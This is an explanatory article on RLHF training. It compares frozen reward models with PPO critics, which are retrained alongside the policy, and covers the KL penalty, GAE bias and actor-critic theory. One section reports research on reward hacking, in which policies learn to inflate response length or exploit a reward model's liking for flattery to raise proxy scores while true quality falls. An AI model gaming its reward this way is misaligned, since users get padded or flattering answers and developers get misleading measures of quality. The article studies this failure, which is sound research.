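# Reward models and value critics in RLHF: why one is frozen, the other is trained with the policy, and how each affects reward hacking

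## What the reward model and the critic each do in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic recipe. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. In the last stage, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this stage the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next piece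 of text.

The classic RLHF recipe uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds a second learned scorer called the critic, or value model. Like the reward model, the critic is usually a language model that outputs numbers instead of words, and it often starts as a copy of the reward model. Developers stop training the reward model before the final reinforcement learning stage, but they keep training the critic until that stage ends.

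### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a theory of agents that move through states, take actions and collect rewards. In *Lecture 3* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual way to apply these terms to text. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$ (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$, gives a probability to every possible next token. The chosen token is then appended to the text to form the next state, so the only randomness comes from sampling the policy.

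An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the response, and the score arrives only there. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the reward model graded whole summaries and gave no reward at the steps in between. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T ,$$

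usually without any discount for later rewards. If the only reward is a score of 0.8 on the last token, then the return is 0.8 from the first token, from the second and from every other one. A response of 300 tokens thus yields a single number, and that number gives no hint of which tokens earned it.

Some implementations avoid having to assign credit to individual tokens by treating the whole response as one action, which is also a valid description of the process. The critic applies when each token is treated as a separate action.

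### The reward model

People are bad at giving consistent marks out of ten and rather better at choosing between two answers, so the training data consist of comparisons. The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

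Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way; a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then looks for the weights $\psi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c) - R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\Big] .$$

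The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally produces word probabilities, is replaced by a layer with a single output. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, would therefore leave the loss unchanged. OpenAI's two papers set the overall level by shifting the scores so that human-written answers average zero. The level for each prompt remains arbitrary, which is one reason a raw score is a poor measure of whether a response was good for that prompt.

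The reward model's scores also only roughly match the human judgements it was trained on. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, about 73%. But such a reward model still makes many mistakes that a policy can find over thousands of training steps.

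In tasks such as mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the response against a known answer. The rest of the training process stays the same.

### The KL penalty

The reward model has seen a limited range of text, and its scores deserve less trust outside it. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare the probabilities that the two give to each token the policy wrote. The reward for token $t$ is

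$$r_t = -\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big),$$

and the last token receives the reward model's score on top. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price; Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 for most runs.

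Suppose a response has four tokens, the differences in log-probability are 0.4, −0.2, 1.0 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reward model gives the response 1.2. The rewards are then −0.02, +0.01, −0.05 and 1.2. The second token's reward is positive because the policy now gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does. The returns are 1.14, 1.16, 1.15 and 1.20, so they still differ little from token to token.

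*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing to a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters much less when a verifier supplies the reward, and Lambert reports that developers then often reduce or drop the penalty.

### The critic

The basic step of this family of algorithms, the policy gradient, changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

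$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) .$$

The gradient points towards weights that make token $y_t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ sets the size and direction of the step. The simplest choice is $\Psi_t = G_t$, the return. This works on average but is very noisy, because returns also depend on how hard the prompt is. On an easy prompt, nearly everything the policy writes gets a high return, including mediocre tokens, while on a hard prompt even good tokens get low returns.

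The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, some estimate of what one would have expected from this state anyway. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, this leaves the expected update unchanged so long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

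The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A poor baseline therefore leaves more noise in the update but doesn't bias it.

A natural baseline is the average return the policy obtains from that state, and the critic is a network that learns to predict it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t = s\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the *current* policy might finish the response. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, minus $V(s)$. It measures how much better the token is than the policy's average from the same prefix.

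Suppose a policy continues the prefix "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. If the reward model gives "Canberra" 1 and "Sydney" 0, the value of the prefix is 0.7, ignoring the KL penalty. "Canberra" then has an advantage of +0.3 and "Sydney" has one of −0.7, so the update makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely. The words "The capital of" have an advantage of about zero because they don't affect which answer follows. A single score at the end would not distinguish these words from the answer.

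In the same example, if training raises the share of "Canberra" completions to 95%, the value of the prefix becomes 0.95, and a critic that still outputs 0.7 is wrong. The reward model's score for the finished sentence stays at 1, because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the sentence or how likely that policy was to write it. The value predicts the score the current policy will get from that prefix, so it changes as training changes the policy.

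The critic is a language model with one scalar output at every token. It often starts from the reward model's weights, as in OpenAI's two papers and the work of Ivison and colleagues. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, says that this gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point. Other developers have started from the fine-tuned or the pretrained language model, and only one of the four other open-source implementations that Ivison and colleagues compared with their own started from the reward model. The summarisation study also kept the critic's weights completely separate from the policy's, because shared weights would let the critic's early updates damage the policy. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model soon diverges from it, because its training target differs from the reward model's.

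### One iteration of PPO

With the parts in place, a single round of training goes as follows.

1. **Sample responses.** The policy answers a batch of prompts. Ivison and colleagues used 64 prompts with one response each, and found that writing the responses took more than 95% of the total training time.
2. **Score them.** The reward model gives each finished response one number, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Some hand-written rules may intervene here. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, replaced the score of any response that ran into the length limit with a large negative number such as −10.
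3. **Compute values and advantages.** The critic reads each response and outputs a prediction at every token. The simplest estimate of the advantage is $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$. Most implementations prefer generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which also draws on the critic's predictions for later tokens.
4. **Update the policy.** PPO maximises the average over tokens of
$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)} .$$
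Here $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage none once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.
5. **Update the critic.** Its loss is the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights and $G_t$ for the return the response actually obtained.

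The policy then generates a new batch, and the round repeats. Each round uses two earlier versions of the policy. $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is at most one batch old, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a version from before the run that never changes.

The order of the last two steps varies. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* puts the critic's update first, but it computes the advantages before either update, so the policy learns from the same numbers in either order. NVIDIA also lets users train the critic alone for the first few rounds, so that its predictions are reasonable before the policy relies on them. NVIDIA's sample configuration makes four passes over each batch, but Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes destabilised training and made only one.

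The critic's targets in step 5 contain no new human judgement, only the reward model's score plus some KL penalties. The critic therefore can't correct the reward model's errors, though it can add its own. For example, if the reward model overrates flattery, even a perfectly accurate critic will predict high returns for a flattering opening.

PPO holds four large networks (policy, reference model, reward model and critic) and trains two of them, and much recent work drops the critic. The two best-known critic-free methods, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sample several responses to the same prompt and compute the baseline from their scores. RLOO subtracts the mean score of the other responses, while GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. As Lambert points out, every token in a response then receives the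 same advantage, whereas a critic would give each token its own.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Training the policy raises its score from the reward model, which only approximates what people want. Researchers call this score the proxy reward, and they call a better available measure of quality the gold reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward hacking" when optimisation shifts the policy towards outputs that score highly on the proxy while true quality gets worse. Over-optimisation describes the same problem over the course of training, when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then falls. The 2020 summarisation study found this pattern. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better, but heavier optimisation produced worse ones, and eventually the reward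 model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The most common form of reward hacking, according to Wang and colleagues, exploits style, particularly length. People tend to prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, and reward models learn this preference and exaggerate it. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but OpenAI's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes the same bias in a newer kind of reward model, generative reward models, which favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

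In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how this bias toward length affects a policy. They trained a model with PPO on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, and its average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared scores within bands of 20 tokens, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer responses. The exact figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same band. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%. On a set of technical questions, more than half of the gain remained. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the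 real reward model, though these judges may well favor longer responses too.

These runs had a critic, but Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, saw the same growth without one. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO against a learned reward model. Its responses on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, grew from 1,139 tokens to 2,374, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. When they scaled the reward down for longer responses, the model reached 85.9 with 1,377 tokens, so the extra thousand tokens did not improve its score on this benchmark. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the unscaled run's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as responses grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. The 8B version's responses also grew longer, but its AlpacaEval score improved slightly. This sort of reward hacking evidently doesn't require a critic, though these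 results don't show whether a bad critic makes it worse.

The table sets the two networks side by side as they work in the classic recipe.

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt and a complete response | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Output | One score per response | One predicted return at every token |
| Training target | A higher score for the response that people preferred (Bradley–Terry loss) | The return that the policy went on to obtain (squared error) |
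| Source of labels | Human comparisons, collected before policy training | The reward model's scores and the KL penalties on the policy's latest responses |
| When updated | Before policy training, then frozen | In every iteration, alongside the policy |
| Role in the policy update | Supplies the reward that training maximises | Supplies the baseline that turns the reward into an advantage for each token |

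## Why the critic is retrained as the policy changes

In the Canberra example, training raised the value of an unfinished sentence, while the reward model's score for the finished one stayed the same. The reason is general. For a prefix $s$ and the possible ways $y$ of completing it, leaving the KL penalty aside,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s)\, R(s, y) .$$

A policy update changes the probabilities $\pi(y \mid s)$ and leaves the rewards $R$ alone.

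### What a stale prediction costs

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the response so far is "17 × 20 + 17 × 4 =". The reward model gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. From this point, the policy reaches the right answer 20% of the time before training and 80% of the time after. The value of the prefix therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the reward model still gives every finished response the same score as before.

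Suppose the critic still outputs 0.2. The advantage, taken as the return minus this prediction, is now +0.8 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. With the correct value of 0.8, it would be +0.2 and −0.8. The mean squared advantages are

$$0.8 \times 0.8^2 + 0.2 \times (-0.2)^2 = 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8)^2 = 0.16 .$$

In general, a baseline $b$ gives

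$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)^2\big] = \text{Var}(G) + (V-b)^2 .$$

The first term, 0.16 here, comes from random sampling, and no baseline for the prefix can remove it. The second term, 0.36, comes from the stale prediction.

The expected policy update is the same in both cases, because neither baseline depends on the token chosen. The noise is different. Consider a token that has no effect on whether the answer comes out right. Its updates should average zero, and they do, but their variance is proportional to the mean squared advantage, so the stale critic makes them 3.25 times as noisy. The relation is looser for tokens that do affect the outcome. (If a single choice between two tokens settled the whole answer, 0.2 would actually be the less noisy baseline in this example.)

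A stale baseline can also be worse than none. In the example, the old prediction still helps, because the mean square with no baseline is 0.8. But if the success rate had fallen from 80% to 20%, the mean square would be 0.52 with a critic stuck at 0.8 and 0.2 with no baseline. These figures all assume that λ is 1. When λ is lower, the advantage also depends on the critic's predictions for later tokens, so a stale critic biases the update as well as adding noise.

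As Lambert notes, PPO's critic predicts the return after KL penalties, and the penalty on a given text changes with the policy. For example, a prefix might have one right and one wrong continuation, with the right one's probability now 0.8, compared with 0.2 under the reference model. If β is 0.05, the penalty lowers the right answer's return by 0.05 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.07, and raises the wrong answer's return by the same amount. The prefix's value is then about 0.76 instead of 0.80.

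### Free labels and human labels

The critic can be retrained without collecting extra labels. The frozen reward model already scores every new response for the policy update, and the same scores serve as the critic's targets. Retraining the reward model would require people to read and compare new responses.

A critic gets far more training targets than a reward model gets human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an earlier OpenAI study, used at most 60,000 human labels and ran the policy for 2 million episodes. Its summaries were up to 75 tokens long, and a critic gets a target at each token, so there were up to 150 million targets. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons and ran 1 million episodes.

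The critic needs this many targets because a single score at the end doesn't separate the good prefixes of a response from the bad ones. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on critics for mathematical reasoning, estimated the true values of some prefixes by sampling continuations. In one response, the chance of success dropped by 0.99 when the policy wrote the false claim that "the only solution is x=0", but the critic's target is the same before and after that claim. Only an average over many responses can show the difference, and those responses have to come from the current policy or one close to it.

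Ziegler and colleagues also ran into the imbalance when they tried to use one network for the reward model and the policy, partly because they hoped joint training would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Several attempts failed. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, but the reward model had only 60,000 labels, so it could keep up only by making many passes over the same labels, which led it to overfit. A critic doesn't have this problem because its data grow at the same rate as the policy's.

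### A fixed reward gives training a fixed objective

Suppose human labels were free. There would still be a reason to leave the reward model alone during policy training, which maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

As long as $R$, $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stay fixed, this objective has a definite best policy, which Ziegler and colleagues give as

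$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} .$$

In the arithmetic example, the best policy answers correctly 80% of the time when β is 0.36 and almost always when β is 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the best policy for a small model with a known reward function, and compared PPO's reward with that estimate. After 2 million episodes PPO was still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. This comparison was possible only because the reward function stayed the same.

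The critic appears in neither formula, so developers can retrain it in every iteration without changing the objective. Retraining the reward model changes $R$ and therefore the best policy, so scores from before and after are no longer comparable. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem with human ratings in an earlier version of their study, when they asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10. The marks drifted during training because the labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output.

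Freezing the reward model also has a drawback, since training moves the policy towards kinds of text that no labeller has compared. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times in some of their runs, but they eventually recommended that developers freeze it during each round of policy training and collect new labels between rounds.

### The critic's update

The critic's loss is a squared error, which is minimised by predicting the average of the targets. If 80% of the returns from a prefix are 1 and the rest are 0, the expected loss is $\tfrac12\big[0.8(v-1)^2 + 0.2v^2\big]$, which is lowest at $v = 0.8$. The loss there is 0.08, so even a perfect critic has a nonzero loss.

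The target may be the observed return or a mixture of observed rewards and the critic's own predictions. The mixture, known as the GAE return, follows from

$$\hat G_t = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, \hat G_{t+1} ,$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the update. With λ = 1 this is the observed return. OpenAI's summarisation study and NVIDIA's sample configuration both set λ to 0.95, which shrinks the weight of the final score by 5% for every token of distance. In a 48-token summary, the final score makes up 9% of the first token's target. In a response of 300 tokens, it makes up practically nothing, and the rest comes from older predictions. A change in the policy's success rate therefore takes many iterations to show up in the targets for early tokens. NVIDIA's library has an option to train the critic with λ = 1 while keeping a lower λ for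 the policy's advantages.

Some implementations also limit how far a prediction can move in one batch. The clipped loss in NVIDIA's library is

$$L_V = \tfrac12 \max\big((V_\phi - \hat G)^2,\; (V_{\text{clip}} - \hat G)^2\big),$$

where $V_{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, restricted to within $\varepsilon_v$ of the old one. Suppose $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2, the old prediction is 0.2 and the target is 1. Once the prediction passes 0.4, the loss stops pushing it up, so getting from 0.2 to 0.8 takes at least three batches or so. NVIDIA's reference recipe uses this $\varepsilon_v$ but rescales rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance and makes it six. The library leaves clipping off by default.

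Two other settings help the critic keep up with the policy. NVIDIA's sample configuration sets the critic's learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶, with a comment that this is typically higher than the policy's. NVIDIA also has an option to train the critic alone at first, for ten steps in its example. This gives the critic a stationary target because the policy does not change during those steps. The policy still has to generate responses, however, and Ivison and colleagues found that generation takes up nearly all the training time, so a warm-up step takes almost as long as an ordinary one.

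To check on the critic, NVIDIA logs its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat G - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat G)} .$$

A value near 1 indicates good predictions, except that a critic whose predictions are all too low by the same amount scores the same as an accurate one, because variance ignores constant offsets. Comparing the average prediction with the average return, both of which NVIDIA also logs, would reveal that kind of lag.

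### How fast the critic has to learn

Reinforcement learning theory calls the policy the actor, and a method that trains it alongside a critic is an actor-critic method. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed a class of these in which the critic learns on a faster timescale than the actor. Write $a_k$ for the actor's step size at update $k$ and $c_k$ for the critic's. In the full paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they require

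$$\sum_k a_k = \sum_k c_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k a_k^2 < \infty, \quad \sum_k c_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \sum_k \left(\frac{a_k}{c_k}\right)^{d} < \infty \;\text{ for some } d > 0 .$$

The infinite sums ensure that the step sizes don't limit how far the actor's and critic's parameters can move, and the finite sums of squares make the noise die out. The last condition makes the actor's steps shrink toward zero relative to the critic's. For example, with actor steps $a_k = 1/k$ and critic steps $c_k = 1/k^{0.6}$, the actor's step at the 10,000th update is a fortieth of the critic's. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic's estimates to settle, so the actor can treat them as nearly correct.

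A slowly changing policy also lets the critic learn from recent episodes because, as Konda and Tsitsiklis observe, they still carry useful information about the current policy. If the critic started afresh in every episode, the method would be close to REINFORCE, a policy gradient method with no learned value function.

The proof shows only that the policy repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to a point where small changes no longer help, and such a point need not be the best policy. For a critic trained with λ below 1, the guarantee holds only up to a tolerance, which shrinks as λ approaches 1. The proof also requires a linear critic, meaning a weighted sum of features, whose span contains the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the critic's remaining error is then orthogonal to the policy gradient.

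Large networks meet few of these conditions. A language-model critic isn't linear, and its learning rates usually don't shrink in the required way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the critic's rate fixed, at 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the two smaller policies and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. A critic that learns ten times as fast as the policy throughout the run still violates the last condition, because the ratio of the policy's rate to the critic's never approaches zero. Newer theory still doesn't cover such networks. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) assumes a linear critic and projects both the actor's and the critic's parameters back into bounded sets.

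The critic may not need to learn faster than the policy. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the policy the faster learner and proves that this method converges on problems small enough to store every value in a table. It also reports that the method performs on par with the usual one, including with nonlinear critics. According to the paper, the usual order loses its theoretical advantage when neural networks are used. For language models, the two-timescale argument is therefore a sensible but unproven rule of thumb.

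The rule also matters less in some RLHF runs than in Konda and Tsitsiklis's setting, where the actor uses the critic's estimate in place of the return. When λ is 1, PPO's critic supplies only a baseline, so a slow critic just adds noise to the policy gradient. PPO's clipping also slows the policy down. If the right answer in the arithmetic example depended on one token, gains of 20% per batch would take eight batches to raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and a critic that needs three batches to adjust could keep up. But if it depended on five tokens, all five could gain 20% at once, and the success rate could rise from 0.2 to 0.5 in a single batch, too fast for that critic.

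### Critics in the early RLHF systems

OpenAI's three early systems differ in how they built the critic.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Critic's weights | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate |
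| Critic's starting point | The pretrained language model, as for the policy | The reward model | The reward model |
| Critic's size | Same network as the policy | Same as the policy | 6 billion for every policy |
| Reward model during policy training | Retrained in the online runs, frozen in the others | Frozen | Frozen |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |

The move to separate weights is based on a direct comparison in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, where policies trained with a separate critic network reached a clearly higher reward than policies that shared a network with the critic. The reward was the reward model's score, so the result shows that the policy optimised better, but not that people preferred the summaries. Separate networks take more memory, but they also allowed OpenAI to start the critic from the reward model. That may not be a good starting point, since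 a reward model learns only from finished responses.

The critic influenced OpenAI's choice of reward model for InstructGPT. Reward models with 175 billion parameters might have predicted the comparisons better, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic. Running both networks at that size would also have required much more compute. OpenAI therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size for every policy, including one 29 times larger. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

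## How errors in the critic bias the policy update

A wrong baseline makes the policy update noisier but leaves it correct on average. But if a wrong prediction from the critic replaces part of the return, a worse token can get a higher advantage than a better one, even when averaged over many samples. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) warn in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a biased update can lead to a policy that isn't even locally optimal, no matter how much data is used. In PPO, the parameter λ sets how much the critic's predictions replace the return.

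### When a baseline adds no bias

A baseline cancels out of the expected update because the probabilities of the next token always sum to one. This holds at each prefix separately, however often the policy reaches it and however wrong the baseline is there. Rewards from before token $t$ cancel for the same reason, since they are a function of the prefix, so the return can start at token $t$.

In the Canberra example, the policy writes "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. For a weight that directly raises the log-odds of "Canberra", the gradient of the log-probability is +0.3 when the policy writes "Canberra" and −0.7 when it writes "Sydney". The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and it stays 0 when multiplied by any baseline that is the same for both answers. If the baseline were 0.2 higher for "Canberra" than for "Sydney", the average of the baseline times the gradient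 would be 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042. Subtracting the baseline would then shrink the update by a fifth, from the correct 0.21 to 0.168.

A baseline can use information beyond the prefix without biasing the policy gradient if, given the prefix, that information is independent of the token chosen. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives this condition and lets a critic use, for example, the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle, or the other responses to the same prompt and their scores. The critic may not use later tokens of the response it is evaluating, or that response's own score. GRPO's group mean breaks the condition because it includes the response's own score, but without the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks every advantage to $(K-1)/K$ of RLOO's, where $K$ is the number of responses in the group.

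The argument still holds with PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$, since multiplying $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ by the ratio gives $\pi_\theta$. It fails with clipping, because whether the clip removes a token's gradient depends on the sign of its advantage, and a bad baseline can flip that sign. The first gradient step on a fresh batch avoids this problem because every ratio is still 1, but in later steps even a pure baseline can bias the update somewhat.

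### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues developed generalised advantage estimation (GAE) for simulated robots. Its building block is the one-step error

$$\hat\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) ,$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction, with $\hat V = 0$ after the last token. The discount γ gives later rewards less weight. A γ below 1 biases the update even when the critic is perfect, and Lambert notes that RLHF sets it to 1 because developers care about the whole completion. The rest of this section does the same.

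If the critic is exact, $\hat\delta_t$ averages out to the advantage of token $t$. One can also observe $k$ rewards before turning to the critic, which gives the $k$-step estimate

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) .$$

GAE takes an exponentially weighted average of all these estimates, and the average simplifies to a sum of one-step errors:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat A_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat A_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat A_t^{(3)} + \dots\big) = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \hat\delta_{t+l} .$$

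With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ = 1, each later prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and leave

$$\hat A_t = G_t - \hat V(s_t) .$$

The critic is then only a baseline. Its errors add noise and no bias, apart from the effect of clipping.

For a response that gets a single score $R$ at its last token $T$, and ignoring the KL penalty, the sum can be rearranged as

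$$\hat A_t = \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\, \hat V(s_{t+l+1}) + \lambda^{T-t} R}_{\text{estimated return}} \;-\; \hat V(s_t) .$$

The estimated return is the GAE return, which can also serve as the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, a score that arrives a hundred tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the remaining weight goes to the critic's predictions at later tokens.

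Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, call λ = 0.95 the usual default in RLHF and trace it to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. Schulman and colleagues got their best results for a walking biped with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. That biped earned a reward at every time step, so even a short horizon contained plenty of real reward, whereas the first twenty tokens of a chatbot's answer usually earn only KL penalties.

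Setting λ to 1 has a cost too. Wang and colleagues point out that the advantages of two neighbouring tokens in the same response then differ by exactly the critic's predicted change in value:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) \qquad (\lambda = 1,\; t < T) .$$

If the critic predicts a rise where the value falls, the two tokens get their credit in the wrong order. Over many responses from the same prefix, the errors cancel. But a policy rarely writes the same long prefix twice, so the errors have to cancel across many different prefixes and updates. Venkatraman and colleagues showed that this noise matters. They ran their main experiments at λ = 1, where a better critic could help only by reducing noise, and critics with extra information led to higher rewards in all four comparisons, with the largest gain for Sudoku.

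### The bias when λ is below 1

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, $\hat V = V + e$, with $e = 0$ after the last token. Each one-step error is then

$$\hat\delta_t = \delta_t + e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t) ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is what an exact critic would give. Putting this into the GAE sum separates the exact part from the part due to errors.

The exact part is $\sum_l \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$. Given the prefix and the token chosen, $\delta_t$ averages to the true advantage $A(s_t, y_t)$. The later terms average to zero because a true value already equals the average of what follows it. The part due to errors is

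$$\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\big(e(s_{t+l+1}) - e(s_{t+l})\big) = -e(s_t) + \sum_{l\ge0}\big(\lambda^l - \lambda^{l+1}\big)\,e(s_{t+l+1}) ,$$

since every later error enters twice, once with weight $\lambda^l$ and once with weight $-\lambda^{l+1}$. Altogether,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \mid s_t, y_t\big] = A(s_t,y_t) \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l+1}) \mid s_t, y_t\big] .$$

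The error at the current prefix, $e(s_t)$, is the same whichever token the policy chooses, so, like any baseline, it does not change the expected policy gradient. The errors at later prefixes do depend on the token. They raise the advantage of tokens that lead to prefixes the critic overrates and lower it for tokens that lead to prefixes the critic underrates. These later errors are multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so they disappear when $\lambda$ is 1.

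Schulman et al. and Venkatraman et al. both say that a λ below 1 biases the policy update when the critic is inaccurate. Yuan et al. argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. Their derivation correctly drops the critic's prediction for the current prefix, but the multi-step returns it keeps still contain predictions for later prefixes, which cause the bias.

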